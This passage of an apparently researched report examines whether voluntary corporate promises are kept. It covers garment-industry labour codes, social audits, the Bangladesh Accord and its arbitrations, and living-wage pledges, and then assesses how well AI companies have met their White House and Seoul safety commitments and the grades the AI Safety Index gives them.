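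On 14 November 2009 Russell and the union reached an agreement. Russell would open a new plant in the area, rehire the 1,200 workers and give them substantial financial help, according to the Maquila Solidarity Network's *Historic Victory* (2009). Russell also promised to stay neutral when workers decided whether to unionise (Clean Clothes Campaign's *Victory for Workers Russell Athletic in Honduras*). The new plant was called Jerzees Nuevo Día ("new day").

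Fruit of the Loom agreed to let union representatives meet workers at all its Honduran factories and to provide training there on the right to organise. A monitoring body would check compliance and hear later complaints. The consortium says the agreement has had a lasting effect on respect for union rights in Honduras, but it helped win the agreement and gives no measurements of this effect. The agreement bound only Fruit of the Loom and covered jobs and union rights, so it did not set a wage for the country's other clothing factories.

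The case has no comparison group of similar companies without a campaign, but the order of events is good evidence that pressure worked. Russell defended the closure for a year and then reversed it at considerable expense, and none of the accounts gives another reason.

### Why universities had more hold than shoppers

Universities earn royalties by licensing companies to use their names and logos. During the 1990s and 2000s, student campaigners persuaded many universities to require their licensees to follow a labour code. According to *The Victory for Workers' Rights in Honduras*, the students also got universities to create the Worker Rights Consortium and, despite fierce lobbying by Nike and others, to make licensees disclose the names and locations of their factories.

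These arrangements solved several problems that had weakened the campaign against Gap. A shopper at Herald Square couldn't easily find out which factory had sewn a shirt or how it treated its workers. The consortium could interview workers and send its findings to every affiliated university. A shopper who stayed away cost Gap the profit on a few garments, whereas one university could end the sale of every Russell garment carrying its name. New students also arrive each year, so a campus campaign that recruits them can outlast its founders, and administrators may not be able to end it by waiting for the protesters to graduate.

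Russell was also bound by contracts with its customers, so it could not rewrite the universities' codes the way Gap could have rewritten its own. It could comply, persuade the universities that it had done nothing wrong, or lose their business.

The Russell case is therefore evidence that pressure can work when institutional buyers apply it through contracts, but only indirect evidence for the power of a public promise. Reputation still mattered, because a labour clause has no effect until someone invokes it. The students mainly targeted the universities, which had to be willing to give up royalties. Universities can't apply this pressure to a brand that sells nothing with their names on it, because it has no licence to lose.

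### Alta Gracia and the cost of paying more

BJ&B, a large cap factory in Villa Altagracia, Dominican Republic, supplied Nike and Reebok. According to the Worker Rights Consortium, its workers won one of the first union contracts in the country's free trade zones with pay and benefits above the legal minimum. The factory closed in 2007. Nova told NPR (2013) that 3,500 people lost their jobs and that the Korean owner moved production to Vietnam and Bangladesh because the industry had come to see Dominican wages of about 80 cents an hour as too high. On that account, the factory closed because wages were lower elsewhere, and the union's gains may have made little difference.

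In April 2010 Knights Apparel, a large supplier of university clothing, opened a new factory on the site. It called the brand Alta Gracia and promised to pay a living wage, meaning enough to support a family decently. The factory's 130 unionised workers earned $114 a week, almost three and a half times the legal minimum of $33, according to *Crim*, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's account of a visit by one of its officials. Nova (2019) told universities in *Alta Gracia Monitoring Report* that by early 2019, under a new owner, the workers still earned more than 2.5 times the minimum.

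The higher wage added about 90 cents to the cost of making a sweatshirt, according to Georgetown University's *Sewing Hope*, which describes a book by John Kline and Sarah Adler-Milstein. The factory still needed enough customers, and it sold through campus bookstores. Kline and a colleague at Georgetown University predicted that it would make a profit in 2015, which they thought would disprove the industry's claim that competition makes a living wage impossible.

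Alta Gracia closed in 2021. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Alta Gracia Workers Have Received Their Severance, on Time and in Full* (2021) describes the closure as forced but doesn't explain the cause. The pandemic had emptied many campuses the year before, so the closure is a poor test of whether a living-wage factory can survive in normal times. But the consortium credits universities' support with enabling the factory to survive for more than a decade. If that support was as important as the consortium suggests, the company was already struggling before the pandemic.

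Even closing Alta Gracia was expensive, because Dominican law bases severance on a worker's actual pay and years of service, and the factory's workers were well paid and had mostly stayed for years. They received $5,145 on average, about five times the usual severance for a Dominican garment worker. Some universities waived royalties the company owed them, which helped it pay in full.

The owners kept their promise for 11 years, and an outside organisation checked every year. However, Alta Gracia did not start a trend. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Alta Gracia Update* called it the only verified living-wage brand in the clothing industry. Other companies kept their university licences while paying much less, so universities evidently did not make a living wage a condition of the licence. Universities had enough influence over Russell to make it reopen a plant, but they left Alta Gracia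 to compete with cheaper shirts in the same shops.

### Codes of conduct across Costa Rica

Alfaro-Ureña, Faber and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible Sourcing?*, studied what happens when codes of conduct spread through a whole economy, which none of these episodes shows. They looked at Costa Rica, where hundreds of multinationals have subsidiaries that buy from local firms. They searched company documents and news reports for new labour rules imposed on suppliers between 2009 and 2019, and found 165, introduced by 135 multinationals. Most of the rules applied to a company's suppliers worldwide. By 2019, suppliers covered by such codes produced 38 percent of the output of Costa Rica's domestic firms.

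The economists linked the codes to tax records of sales between firms and to social security records of workers' earnings. They used an event study, which tracks outcomes for several years before and after an event, to compare suppliers whose customer had introduced a code with suppliers to other multinationals. Multinationals might have introduced codes just when their Costa Rican suppliers were running into trouble for other reasons, so the economists repeated the analysis using only the timing of codes that headquarters had imposed worldwide. They found similar results.

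Four years after a code was introduced, suppliers' sales were about 7 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, and employment was about 6 percent lower. Monthly earnings of workers who stayed rose by 1.5 percent on average. Most of that gain went to workers who had started in the lowest-paid quarter, whose earnings rose by 4 to 5 percent. Suppliers also hired fewer low-paid workers relative to high-paid ones.

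These were mostly small firms, with a median of eight employees, and only 14 percent were manufacturers, so the results are weak evidence about large clothing factories. But like Indonesia in the 1990s, Costa Rica had fairly demanding labour laws and few people to enforce them, with 92 inspectors for the whole country in 2015. The economists explain in a summary for VoxEU that many codes required suppliers to obey local law, and that multinationals often wrote the codes into contracts and backed them with audits. Part of the effect may again have come from private buyers enforcing local labour law.

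Using a model of the whole Costa Rican economy, the economists estimated that codes raised the average worker's welfare by only 0.2 percent. The 29 percent of low-wage workers who had jobs at affected suppliers gained 8.1 percent, while other low-wage workers lost 3.1 percent. Affected suppliers wanted fewer low-paid workers, which pushed down wages elsewhere, and they passed some of their higher costs on to local customers.

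Those national figures are less certain than the measured changes in sales and earnings. The model's estimate that codes raised the cost of low-wage labour by about 12 percent is inferred from the fall in suppliers' sales, and the model assumes that workers received the whole increase through pay, benefits and better conditions. If suppliers spent part of the money on paperwork, the affected workers gained less. The overall conclusion has also changed since an earlier version, *Responsible sourcing?* (2021), which concluded that the gains went mainly to low-wage workers and reduced inequality.

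Campaigners can't claim credit for even the measured gains without more evidence. The economists matched 191 of the multinationals to a database of activist campaigns and found no sign that bad publicity tended to precede a new code. Companies may still have been trying to avoid a future scandal, or to keep up with rivals that campaigners had targeted. A later article, *The promise and pitfalls of responsible sourcing in global value chains* (Alfaro Ureña, Faber and colleagues, 2024), lists altruism, fear of reputational damage and a wish to attract customers as possible motives. The Costa Rican study is good evidence that codes can change how suppliers treat their workers, but only weak evidence about why companies adopt them.

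### Pay set from headquarters

Multinationals also tend to pay more than local firms in poor countries, possibly for reasons unrelated to activists. In *Across-Country Wage Compression in Multinationals*, Hjort, Li and Sarsons (2025) studied pay records from 2000 to 2015 for particular jobs at 1,215 multinational employers in more than 170 cities. They found that many employers partly tie pay abroad to pay for the same job at headquarters. The link was strongest for low-skilled jobs such as cleaning, driving and guarding.

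Increases in the minimum wage in an employer's home country or US state provide a test of whether headquarters pay caused the difference. These increases had no legal force abroad, but low-skilled workers' pay at the employer's foreign offices rose in the same year, relative to pay at other multinationals in the same city. Changes in exchange rates that raised the dollar value of headquarters pay had a similar effect. Brazilian employment records showed the same pattern and little change in the number of jobs, so new technology or a local hiring boom is unlikely to explain the raises.

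A researcher who saw high wages at a foreign-owned plant could therefore credit campaigners with wages that the company's ordinary pay rules had produced. Such rules explain some cases better than others. Hjort and colleagues studied workplaces that multinationals run themselves, mostly local head offices, but Taiwanese investors owned the Mandarin factory and Gap was only its customer. The suppliers in Costa Rica were also separate firms, and their low-paid workers' earnings rose after a customer introduced a code. Fruit of the Loom did own the Jerzees plants, but a company-wide pay rule would not explain why the company reopened one after a year of refusing.

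Pay rules may also partly reflect public pressure. Hjort and colleagues suggest that companies might link wages across countries partly because customers or staff at home think large differences are unfair. If so, public opinion could raise pay abroad without a campaign against any particular factory, and a study of individual campaigns would miss that effect.

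## Audits and the Bangladesh Accord: voluntary codes compared with a binding contract

When a campaign succeeded, the brand usually published a code of conduct and arranged social audits of its suppliers. Auditing firms estimate that they earn at least $300 million a year from this work, according to Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022). After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, a large group of brands signed a stricter agreement, a contract with trade unions that let the unions take the brands to arbitration. A second group of brands set up a rival safety scheme that gave unions no such power. Comparing the two schemes helps to show what a contract adds to a promise, although brands chose which one to join.

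### What Nike's own audits found

Nike let the political scientist Richard Locke study its inspectors' records. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause analysed audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Suppliers averaged 65 percent on Nike's most detailed audit, with scores ranging from about 20 to about 90 percent. Conditions had stayed the same or got worse at almost 80 percent of the factories the researchers could follow over time. That figure makes the results look slightly worse than they were, because it includes factories that started with good conditions and kept them, but most suppliers had plenty of room to improve.

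Scores varied a good deal by country and were higher where the rule of law was stronger. They were also higher at smaller factories and at those Nike's staff visited more often, though Nike may have sent staff more often to suppliers it already liked. Codes were meant to make up for weak government enforcement, so it is a bad sign that suppliers followed Nike's code least where governments were weakest.

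Factories with similar audit scores could also differ widely in how they treated workers. Locke and other colleagues compared two Mexican T-shirt factories that had done about equally well in Nike's audits. Workers at one earned more and had much more control over how they did their jobs.

Locke came to think that Nike would achieve more by helping suppliers manage production, and tested the idea with Greg Distelhorst and Jens Hainmueller in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017). Nike had encouraged its clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, which reorganises work to cut waste and delay. The researchers used difference-in-differences on more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries, and found that adoption was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in violations, mostly of rules on wages and hours. They found no effect on health and safety. Perhaps managers treated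 workers better where this also helped production, but had no such reason to spend money on safety measures such as fire exits.

Nike's disappointing results were not unusual. In *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling*, Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked at why private codes had not produced lasting improvements. They studied the Chinese suppliers of a clothing company and a home products company. They found that suppliers with better audit scores did not comply better on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security, and neither did suppliers that had worked with the buyer for longer.

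Later work by Kuruvilla's group at Cornell University suggests why good audit scores meant so little. After two years of negotiation and a promise of secrecy, companies and suppliers gave the team 40,458 audits from 13 countries. *Why apparel brands’ efforts to police their supply chains aren’t working*, published in The Conversation, reports that about 45 percent of them relied on falsified or otherwise unreliable information. The share was above half for the 31,652 audits from China and India, which implies that it was no more than about 27 percent across the other 11 countries. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. A brand that rewarded high scores would therefore have rewarded some factories that had falsified their information.

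### How a factory passes

Factories get advance notice of many audits. Auditors and industry experts told Human Rights Watch that managers use the time to unlock exits, prepare a second set of books and rehearse workers' answers, sometimes with the help of consultants who specialise in passing audits. Some managers warn workers that they will lose their jobs if the audit goes badly, which may well be true if the brand then takes its orders elsewhere. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) presents evidence of such deception in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. It also notes that recruiters may hide abuses from the factory itself, so even an honest manager can mislead an auditor.

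Auditors rarely have time to detect any of this. A former official at a European brand said auditors get a day or two to check everything from pay to fire safety. In a 2020 survey of 250 brands, only 10 percent reported that their auditors interviewed workers away from the factory. By contrast, one unusually thorough investigation of an Asian manufacturer took 100 staff days and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers.

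Short visits are especially bad at detecting abuse that leaves no paperwork. The auditing firm ELEVATE surveyed workers in Bangladesh, and 30 percent of them said they had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment. Its audits over the same period recorded inhumane treatment of any kind in 0.18 percent of cases. The two figures measure different things, but that cannot explain such a large gap.

Auditors are also under pressure to please whoever pays them. One auditor in Myanmar submitted a report with more than 20 findings and got it back with nine, because the brand wanted the factory to pass. The pressure seems to be worse when the supplier pays. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits in *What shapes the gatekeepers?* and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, when they had less training, or when someone on the team had visited the supplier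 before.

That comparison leaves open whether suppliers that pay for audits have better factories to begin with. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, addresses that problem with an experiment on pollution audits in India. It found that audits were 80 percent more likely to be falsely favourable when the factory chose and paid the auditor. When factories had to use auditors they neither chose nor paid directly, the reports became more accurate and the factories' performance improved. The AI companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have promised to hire their own external auditor, which is much closer to the arrangement that produced less accurate reports.

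Even after an accurate audit, somebody has to pay for repairs or higher wages, and the brand's own conduct often makes that harder. A brand that demands lower prices or faster delivery pushes its supplier towards the underpayment and overtime that the brand's code forbids, but auditors do not usually examine how brands set prices and deadlines. Transparentem contacted 46 brands about Malaysian factories where migrant workers had paid recruitment fees. According to Human Rights Watch, 34 of the brands agreed to work on a remedy, and eight contributed money to repay the workers.

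Brands also have less reason to look hard for some violations than for others. Mark Anner, who had helped monitor Gap's supplier in El Salvador, later coded 805 audits by the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring body founded by companies and moderate campaign groups. In *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights*, published by the Scholars Strategy Network, he argues that companies are warier of union rights than of most other rights, because unions limit what managers can do and don't improve the company's image.

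### A safety certificate three weeks before a fire

On 20 August 2012 the Italian firm RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a private standard for safety and other working conditions. On 11 September a fire there killed more than 250 people. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* cites a federal report which found that the factory had no fire alarms and that two exits on the second floor were permanently locked.

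RINA itself had never visited the factory. It had subcontracted the audit to a company without accreditation from the body that oversees SA8000 certifiers. Survivors said that managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors, and a worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on the days when auditors came. RINA has defended the audit by saying that the factory met the standard when inspectors saw it, about two months before the fire. If the workers are right, that may be partly true, but it is weak evidence of how safe the factory was on other days.

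In 2020 a Karachi court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death. Clean Clothes Campaign criticised the verdict in *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. Even if arson started the fire, people died partly because they could not get out.

The factory's main customer was the German retailer KiK. In December 2012 KiK signed a memorandum agreeing to pay $1 million immediately and to negotiate long-term compensation. It paid the $1 million, but by July 2014 it was arguing that the memorandum was not legally binding and that it had already done its moral duty. In September 2016 KiK agreed to pay another $5.15 million, days after a German court accepted jurisdiction over a lawsuit by four survivors and relatives. Campaigners had been holding vigils and circulating petitions throughout, so their pressure and the lawsuit may both have contributed to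 the second payment.

### Two schemes after Rana Plaza

Social auditors had also visited factories in Rana Plaza before it collapsed on 24 April 2013. On 15 May, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which more than 200 companies from over 20 countries eventually joined. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) sets out its terms. Gap had asked for changes to how the Accord settled disputes, and neither it nor Walmart signed. In July they helped found the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a coalition of 29 companies that also included Target, according to the International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards*.

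The table compares the two schemes as they stood until 2018. The figures for repairs and suspensions are the schemes' own.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and enforce the award in its home courts | Members owed duties to one another, but unions and workers could not enforce them |
| Union role | Unions signed, and shared control of the steering committee with brands | No union signed; the board included some outsiders |
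| Inspections | A safety inspector chosen by the steering committee directed them | Engineering firms approved by the Alliance carried them out |
| Repairs | About 85 percent of the original hazards by mid-2018 | 93 percent of required repairs by late 2018 |
| Sanctions on factories | Loss of business with every signatory | Loss of business with every member; 178 factories suspended |

The repair figures do not show that the Alliance did better, because it covered fewer than half as many factories and its figure is from several months later. Many factories also supplied members of both schemes, so some of the Alliance's repairs may have been due to the Accord. Still, the Alliance's suppliers fixed most of what inspectors found, even though no union could sue its members. Factories needed orders, which gave brands power over them under either scheme.

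The larger difference was in who had power over the brands. Each Accord signatory had to sort its Bangladeshi suppliers into tiers. Factories that together made at least 30 percent of the brand's output in Bangladesh had to accept inspections, repairs and fire-safety training. The brand then had to require inspections and repairs at enough other major or long-term suppliers to bring the total to 65 percent. Occasional and minor suppliers needed only an initial inspection to identify serious risks.

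The Accord also required signatories to negotiate prices that let suppliers afford the repairs, a problem that ordinary social audits ignore. The steering committee, chaired by the International Labour Organization, published inspection reports and identified factories that were slow to act, which made breaches easier to detect. Arbitration made it more likely that a brand would face consequences for them. A brand could not change its duties without the unions' agreement, though it could refuse to sign again when the contract expired.

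### The unions take two brands to arbitration

In 2016 two union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used the Accord's arbitration clause against two global fashion brands. They alleged that the brands had failed to make suppliers complete repairs on time and had not negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable. The first case began on 8 July and the second on 11 October, according to *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), a summary by the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which administered both cases.

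The early stages of the arbitration were slow. The two sides disagreed about who should be the presiding arbitrator, and the 2013 contract had no procedure for choosing one in that case. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it had jurisdiction and could hear the claims. It also ordered that the brands' names stay secret.

Both cases settled before the hearing planned for March 2018, the first by 15 December 2017 and the second by 18 January 2018. Textile World's *Global Unions Reach $2.3 Million Bangladesh Accord Settlement With Multinational Brand* (2018) reports that the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund run by the unions. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 a factory. The terms of the first settlement are mostly confidential, but *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018), a note by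 the law firm LALIVE, reports that, according to the unions, the two settlements together would ensure repairs at more than 200 factories. Both brands had met the terms of their settlements by June 2018.

The settlements are good evidence that a contract can work without a public scandal, because shoppers could not punish companies whose names they did not know. The brands may have feared that a hearing would expose them, but they also faced legal costs and an award that courts could enforce. Each dispute took between 15 and 18 months to settle, while the families of the Karachi dead waited four years for KiK's second payment. But because both brands settled, the tribunal never ruled on whether either had broken the contract or what a breach should cost.

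### The agreements that followed

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, when its five-year term ended. The Accord's signatories agreed a second version, which took effect in May 2018 and named the Permanent Court of Arbitration as the venue for disputes. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government wanted the foreign inspectors to leave, and after a long court dispute the Accord handed its inspections to a new local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, in June 2020. Factory owners sit on the council's board alongside brands and unions, so the companies under inspection now have a say in how the council works.

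The brands' own obligations continued under the International Accord, which began in September 2021 and expanded to Pakistan in 2023. *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord* (Lawler, 2026) reports that it had 300 signatories by September 2026, the most so far. IndustriALL's *International Accord* (2026) credits the agreement with improving safety for millions of workers, though IndustriALL is a party to it and has an interest in its success. Brands are still signing more than 13 years after Rana Plaza, long after most of their customers stopped reading about the disaster. The number of signatories does not show whether inspectors are still as strict as they were before 2020.

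### Safer work, but a brief rise in wages

In *The Effect of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) used six rounds of Bangladesh's national labour force survey to compare garment workers with a synthetic control group drawn from other industries. They estimated that garment workers' conditions improved after the disaster. Women's wages rose at first but fell in the longer run, and workers became less likely to have a formal contract.

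The study measures the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse, including, as Bossavie and colleagues note, a higher minimum wage and retailers' growing reluctance to subcontract to small factories. The minimum wage may explain why the pay gain was short-lived. The government raised it in December 2013, then not again for five years, while prices kept rising. The Accord and the Alliance covered safety and set no wages, so it makes sense that conditions improved more reliably than pay.

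Wages are still in dispute. In November 2026, after protests over the minimum wage, Clean Clothes Campaign called on every fashion brand that buys from Bangladesh to support the workers (Lawler, 2026, *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers*).

Critics worried that stricter rules would drive buyers away. *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, says that some multinationals moved out of the country after the disaster. If so, too few left to shrink the industry's place in the economy. Garments made up 83 percent of Bangladesh's exports in 2017, up from 53 percent in 1995, according to the three economists' VoxEU column.

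An experiment on the Alliance gives a cleaner test of what brands can achieve. In 2013 Bangladesh changed its labour law to require joint worker-manager safety committees. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with the Alliance's 29 buyers as they began to enforce this rule on their suppliers. Of 84 factories, 41 were randomly assigned to the Alliance's programme and the rest served as a comparison group. Because the assignment was random, differences in factory size or management are unlikely to explain the result.

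The factories in the programme complied better with the law. Boudreau's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws* also reports small but statistically significant improvements in measures of physical safety and of workers' awareness of safety. The programme did not seem to make factories much less efficient. In an earlier summary of the results, Boudreau reported that the gains came from well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not become safer or more compliant, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

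This is the strongest evidence in the section that brands can improve factories even when no union can sue them. As in Indonesia, though, they did it by enforcing a local law. Boudreau tested whether factories obey brands. Because all 29 buyers had already committed themselves to the programme, the experiment provides little evidence about whether brands will keep up expensive promises, which is the problem the Accord's arbitration clause was meant to address.

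### Living-wage pledges in 2026

Many companies have promised to pay a living wage rather than just the legal minimum, but outsiders usually have no contract they can use to enforce the promise. World Benchmarking Alliance's *State of play of corporate performance on living wages* (2026) assessed 2,000 of the world's most influential companies across many industries. It found 91 that disclosed paying their own staff a living wage or having a credible plan to do so, 47 more than in the 2024 assessment. Only 49 met the Alliance's expectations on living wages in their supply chains, where the factory campaigns had concentrated.

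Another 82 companies expressed an intention to pay a living wage without setting a date or a measurable target. The World Benchmarking Alliance counted 42 companies that no longer met its criteria, mostly because it had made the criteria stricter. But five (General Motors, Valero Energy, Arconic, América Móvil and ACCIONA) had weakened or withdrawn their commitments, either by no longer reporting on living wages or by switching to vaguer phrases such as "equitable salaries". These are only five of 2,000 companies, and none is a clothing brand, but an Accord signatory could not have dropped its safety obligations this way.

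Law and unions seem to matter here too. About 8 percent of European companies met the living-wage benchmark, compared with 2 percent elsewhere. The World Benchmarking Alliance suggests that Europe's reporting rules and higher minimum wages may partly explain the difference. Companies that met the Alliance's standard for disclosing collective bargaining were three times as likely to guarantee a living wage. This does not prove that bargaining raised pay, since companies that already pay well may also be more willing to deal with unions and publish the details.

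## How well AI companies have kept their promises to governments

Unions could take the brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord to arbitration, but nobody gained a comparable power over the AI companies that made safety promises to governments in 2023 and 2024. Any pressure to keep those promises had to come from people who found out what the companies were doing. Researchers and campaigners have since tried to apply that pressure by publicly grading the companies.

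### Promises in Washington and Seoul

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. According to the fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised security testing before release (partly by independent experts), and said they would share information about risks with governments and other companies, protect unreleased model weights, and help outsiders report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

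The commitments had no deadlines or penalties and were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Wang and colleagues also point out that the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company could release a model slightly weaker than the best available, and the commitments would not apply to it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

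The promises made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed, including xAI, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each framework to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not do so would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text let companies change their approach if they gave reasons in public, and it set no penalty for missing the deadline.

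### Who published a framework

Anyone can check whether a company published its safety framework by the deadline of 10 February 2025. A month later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with frameworks. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and first proposed such policies. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, though xAI's framework was only a draft. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, were not original signatories.

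The other six were IBM, Samsung, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. In December 2025 METR still listed the same twelve companies. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

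The deadline seems to have had an effect. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nine more companies had published one by the following March, and the documents from Cohere and xAI are dated February 2025. This is fairly good evidence that a clear promise with a date can get companies to act, even with no penalty for breaking it, at least when keeping it requires little more than writing a document.

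Many of the documents left out what the companies had promised to put in them. METR found thresholds for dangerous abilities in nine of the twelve. Eight set conditions for halting a model's release and seven for halting its development. The documents from Cohere, xAI and Nvidia set neither. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fulfilled every part of the Seoul commitment. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had both published frameworks. The group's highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic.

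Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company is following its framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. But they found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

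### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments, which are harder to assess because they mostly concern conduct. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded with quotations from the commitments. For example, they split the commitment on risks to society into four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. A company earned that point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

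The 16 companies received 480 scores in total. The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 363 scores, about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the scoring involved a good deal of judgment, which the researchers attribute partly to ambiguous wording.

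The 16 companies averaged about 52 percent (versions of the paper give figures from 52 to 54). OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every type of risk named in the commitments.

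Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven got zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Some of the zeros mean little, because several signatories develop few models of their own and have few weights to protect. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, but it also reports that no company got full marks. With eleven zeros, the average could be at most 20.8 percent, so 17 is the more believable figure.

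The opposite problem inflated the best result, an average of 92 percent for marking AI-generated images and audio. Half the companies made no models that produce either, and most of them got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, while those that signed in September scored less than 45 percent. The September group had almost as long to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the July scores are high partly because of things the companies would have done without promising anything.

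The method gives a zero to a company that does the work in secret, and it can also overrate one that publishes the right documents. OpenAI got all three points for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. Wang and colleagues' rules excluded such evidence.

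They also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company undercut it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 52 percent average therefore measures how much evidence of compliance the companies had published, and the share of promises they kept could be higher or lower.

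### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, grades a wider range of conduct, including some that companies have made no promises about. Its July 2026 index graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Institute staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

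No company scored above a C-plus, and three failed. The table compares these results with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025). Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
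| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in July, and the average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Some of the changes were tiny. OpenAI lost its C-plus because its score fell by 0.03. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause pledges.

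The two editions are not perfectly comparable. Two of the eight reviewers left after December and one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current harms area. The new indicators do not explain the general decline, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba all got better grades for current harms. Many of the drops were in risk assessment, where Anthropic and OpenAI went from B to C-plus and three Chinese companies fell to F. The change in reviewers may account for some of these drops.

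The institute has a stake in the results. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules in the United States, and low grades support its case. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, one of the institute's own projects. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or not answering its survey, though these are only two of the 37 indicators. Wang and colleagues, whose scoring leaves less room for opinion, ranked the same three companies highest.

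### Does grading change what companies do?

Some companies care enough to answer the institute's survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that, for the first time, five leading companies had taken part. Not all five were new to it, since the July 2026 report describes xAI's failure to reply as its first since the index began. In December the institute credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with becoming more transparent by completing the survey, in which they gave details of whistleblowing policies that they had not previously made public.

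Meta's rise from sixth to fourth is stronger evidence. In December the institute advised Meta to answer the survey, test its models more thoroughly and explain its methods. By July Meta had answered the survey, run more internal and external tests, and published a more detailed safety framework. Its new score would have put it fourth even if no other company's score had changed.

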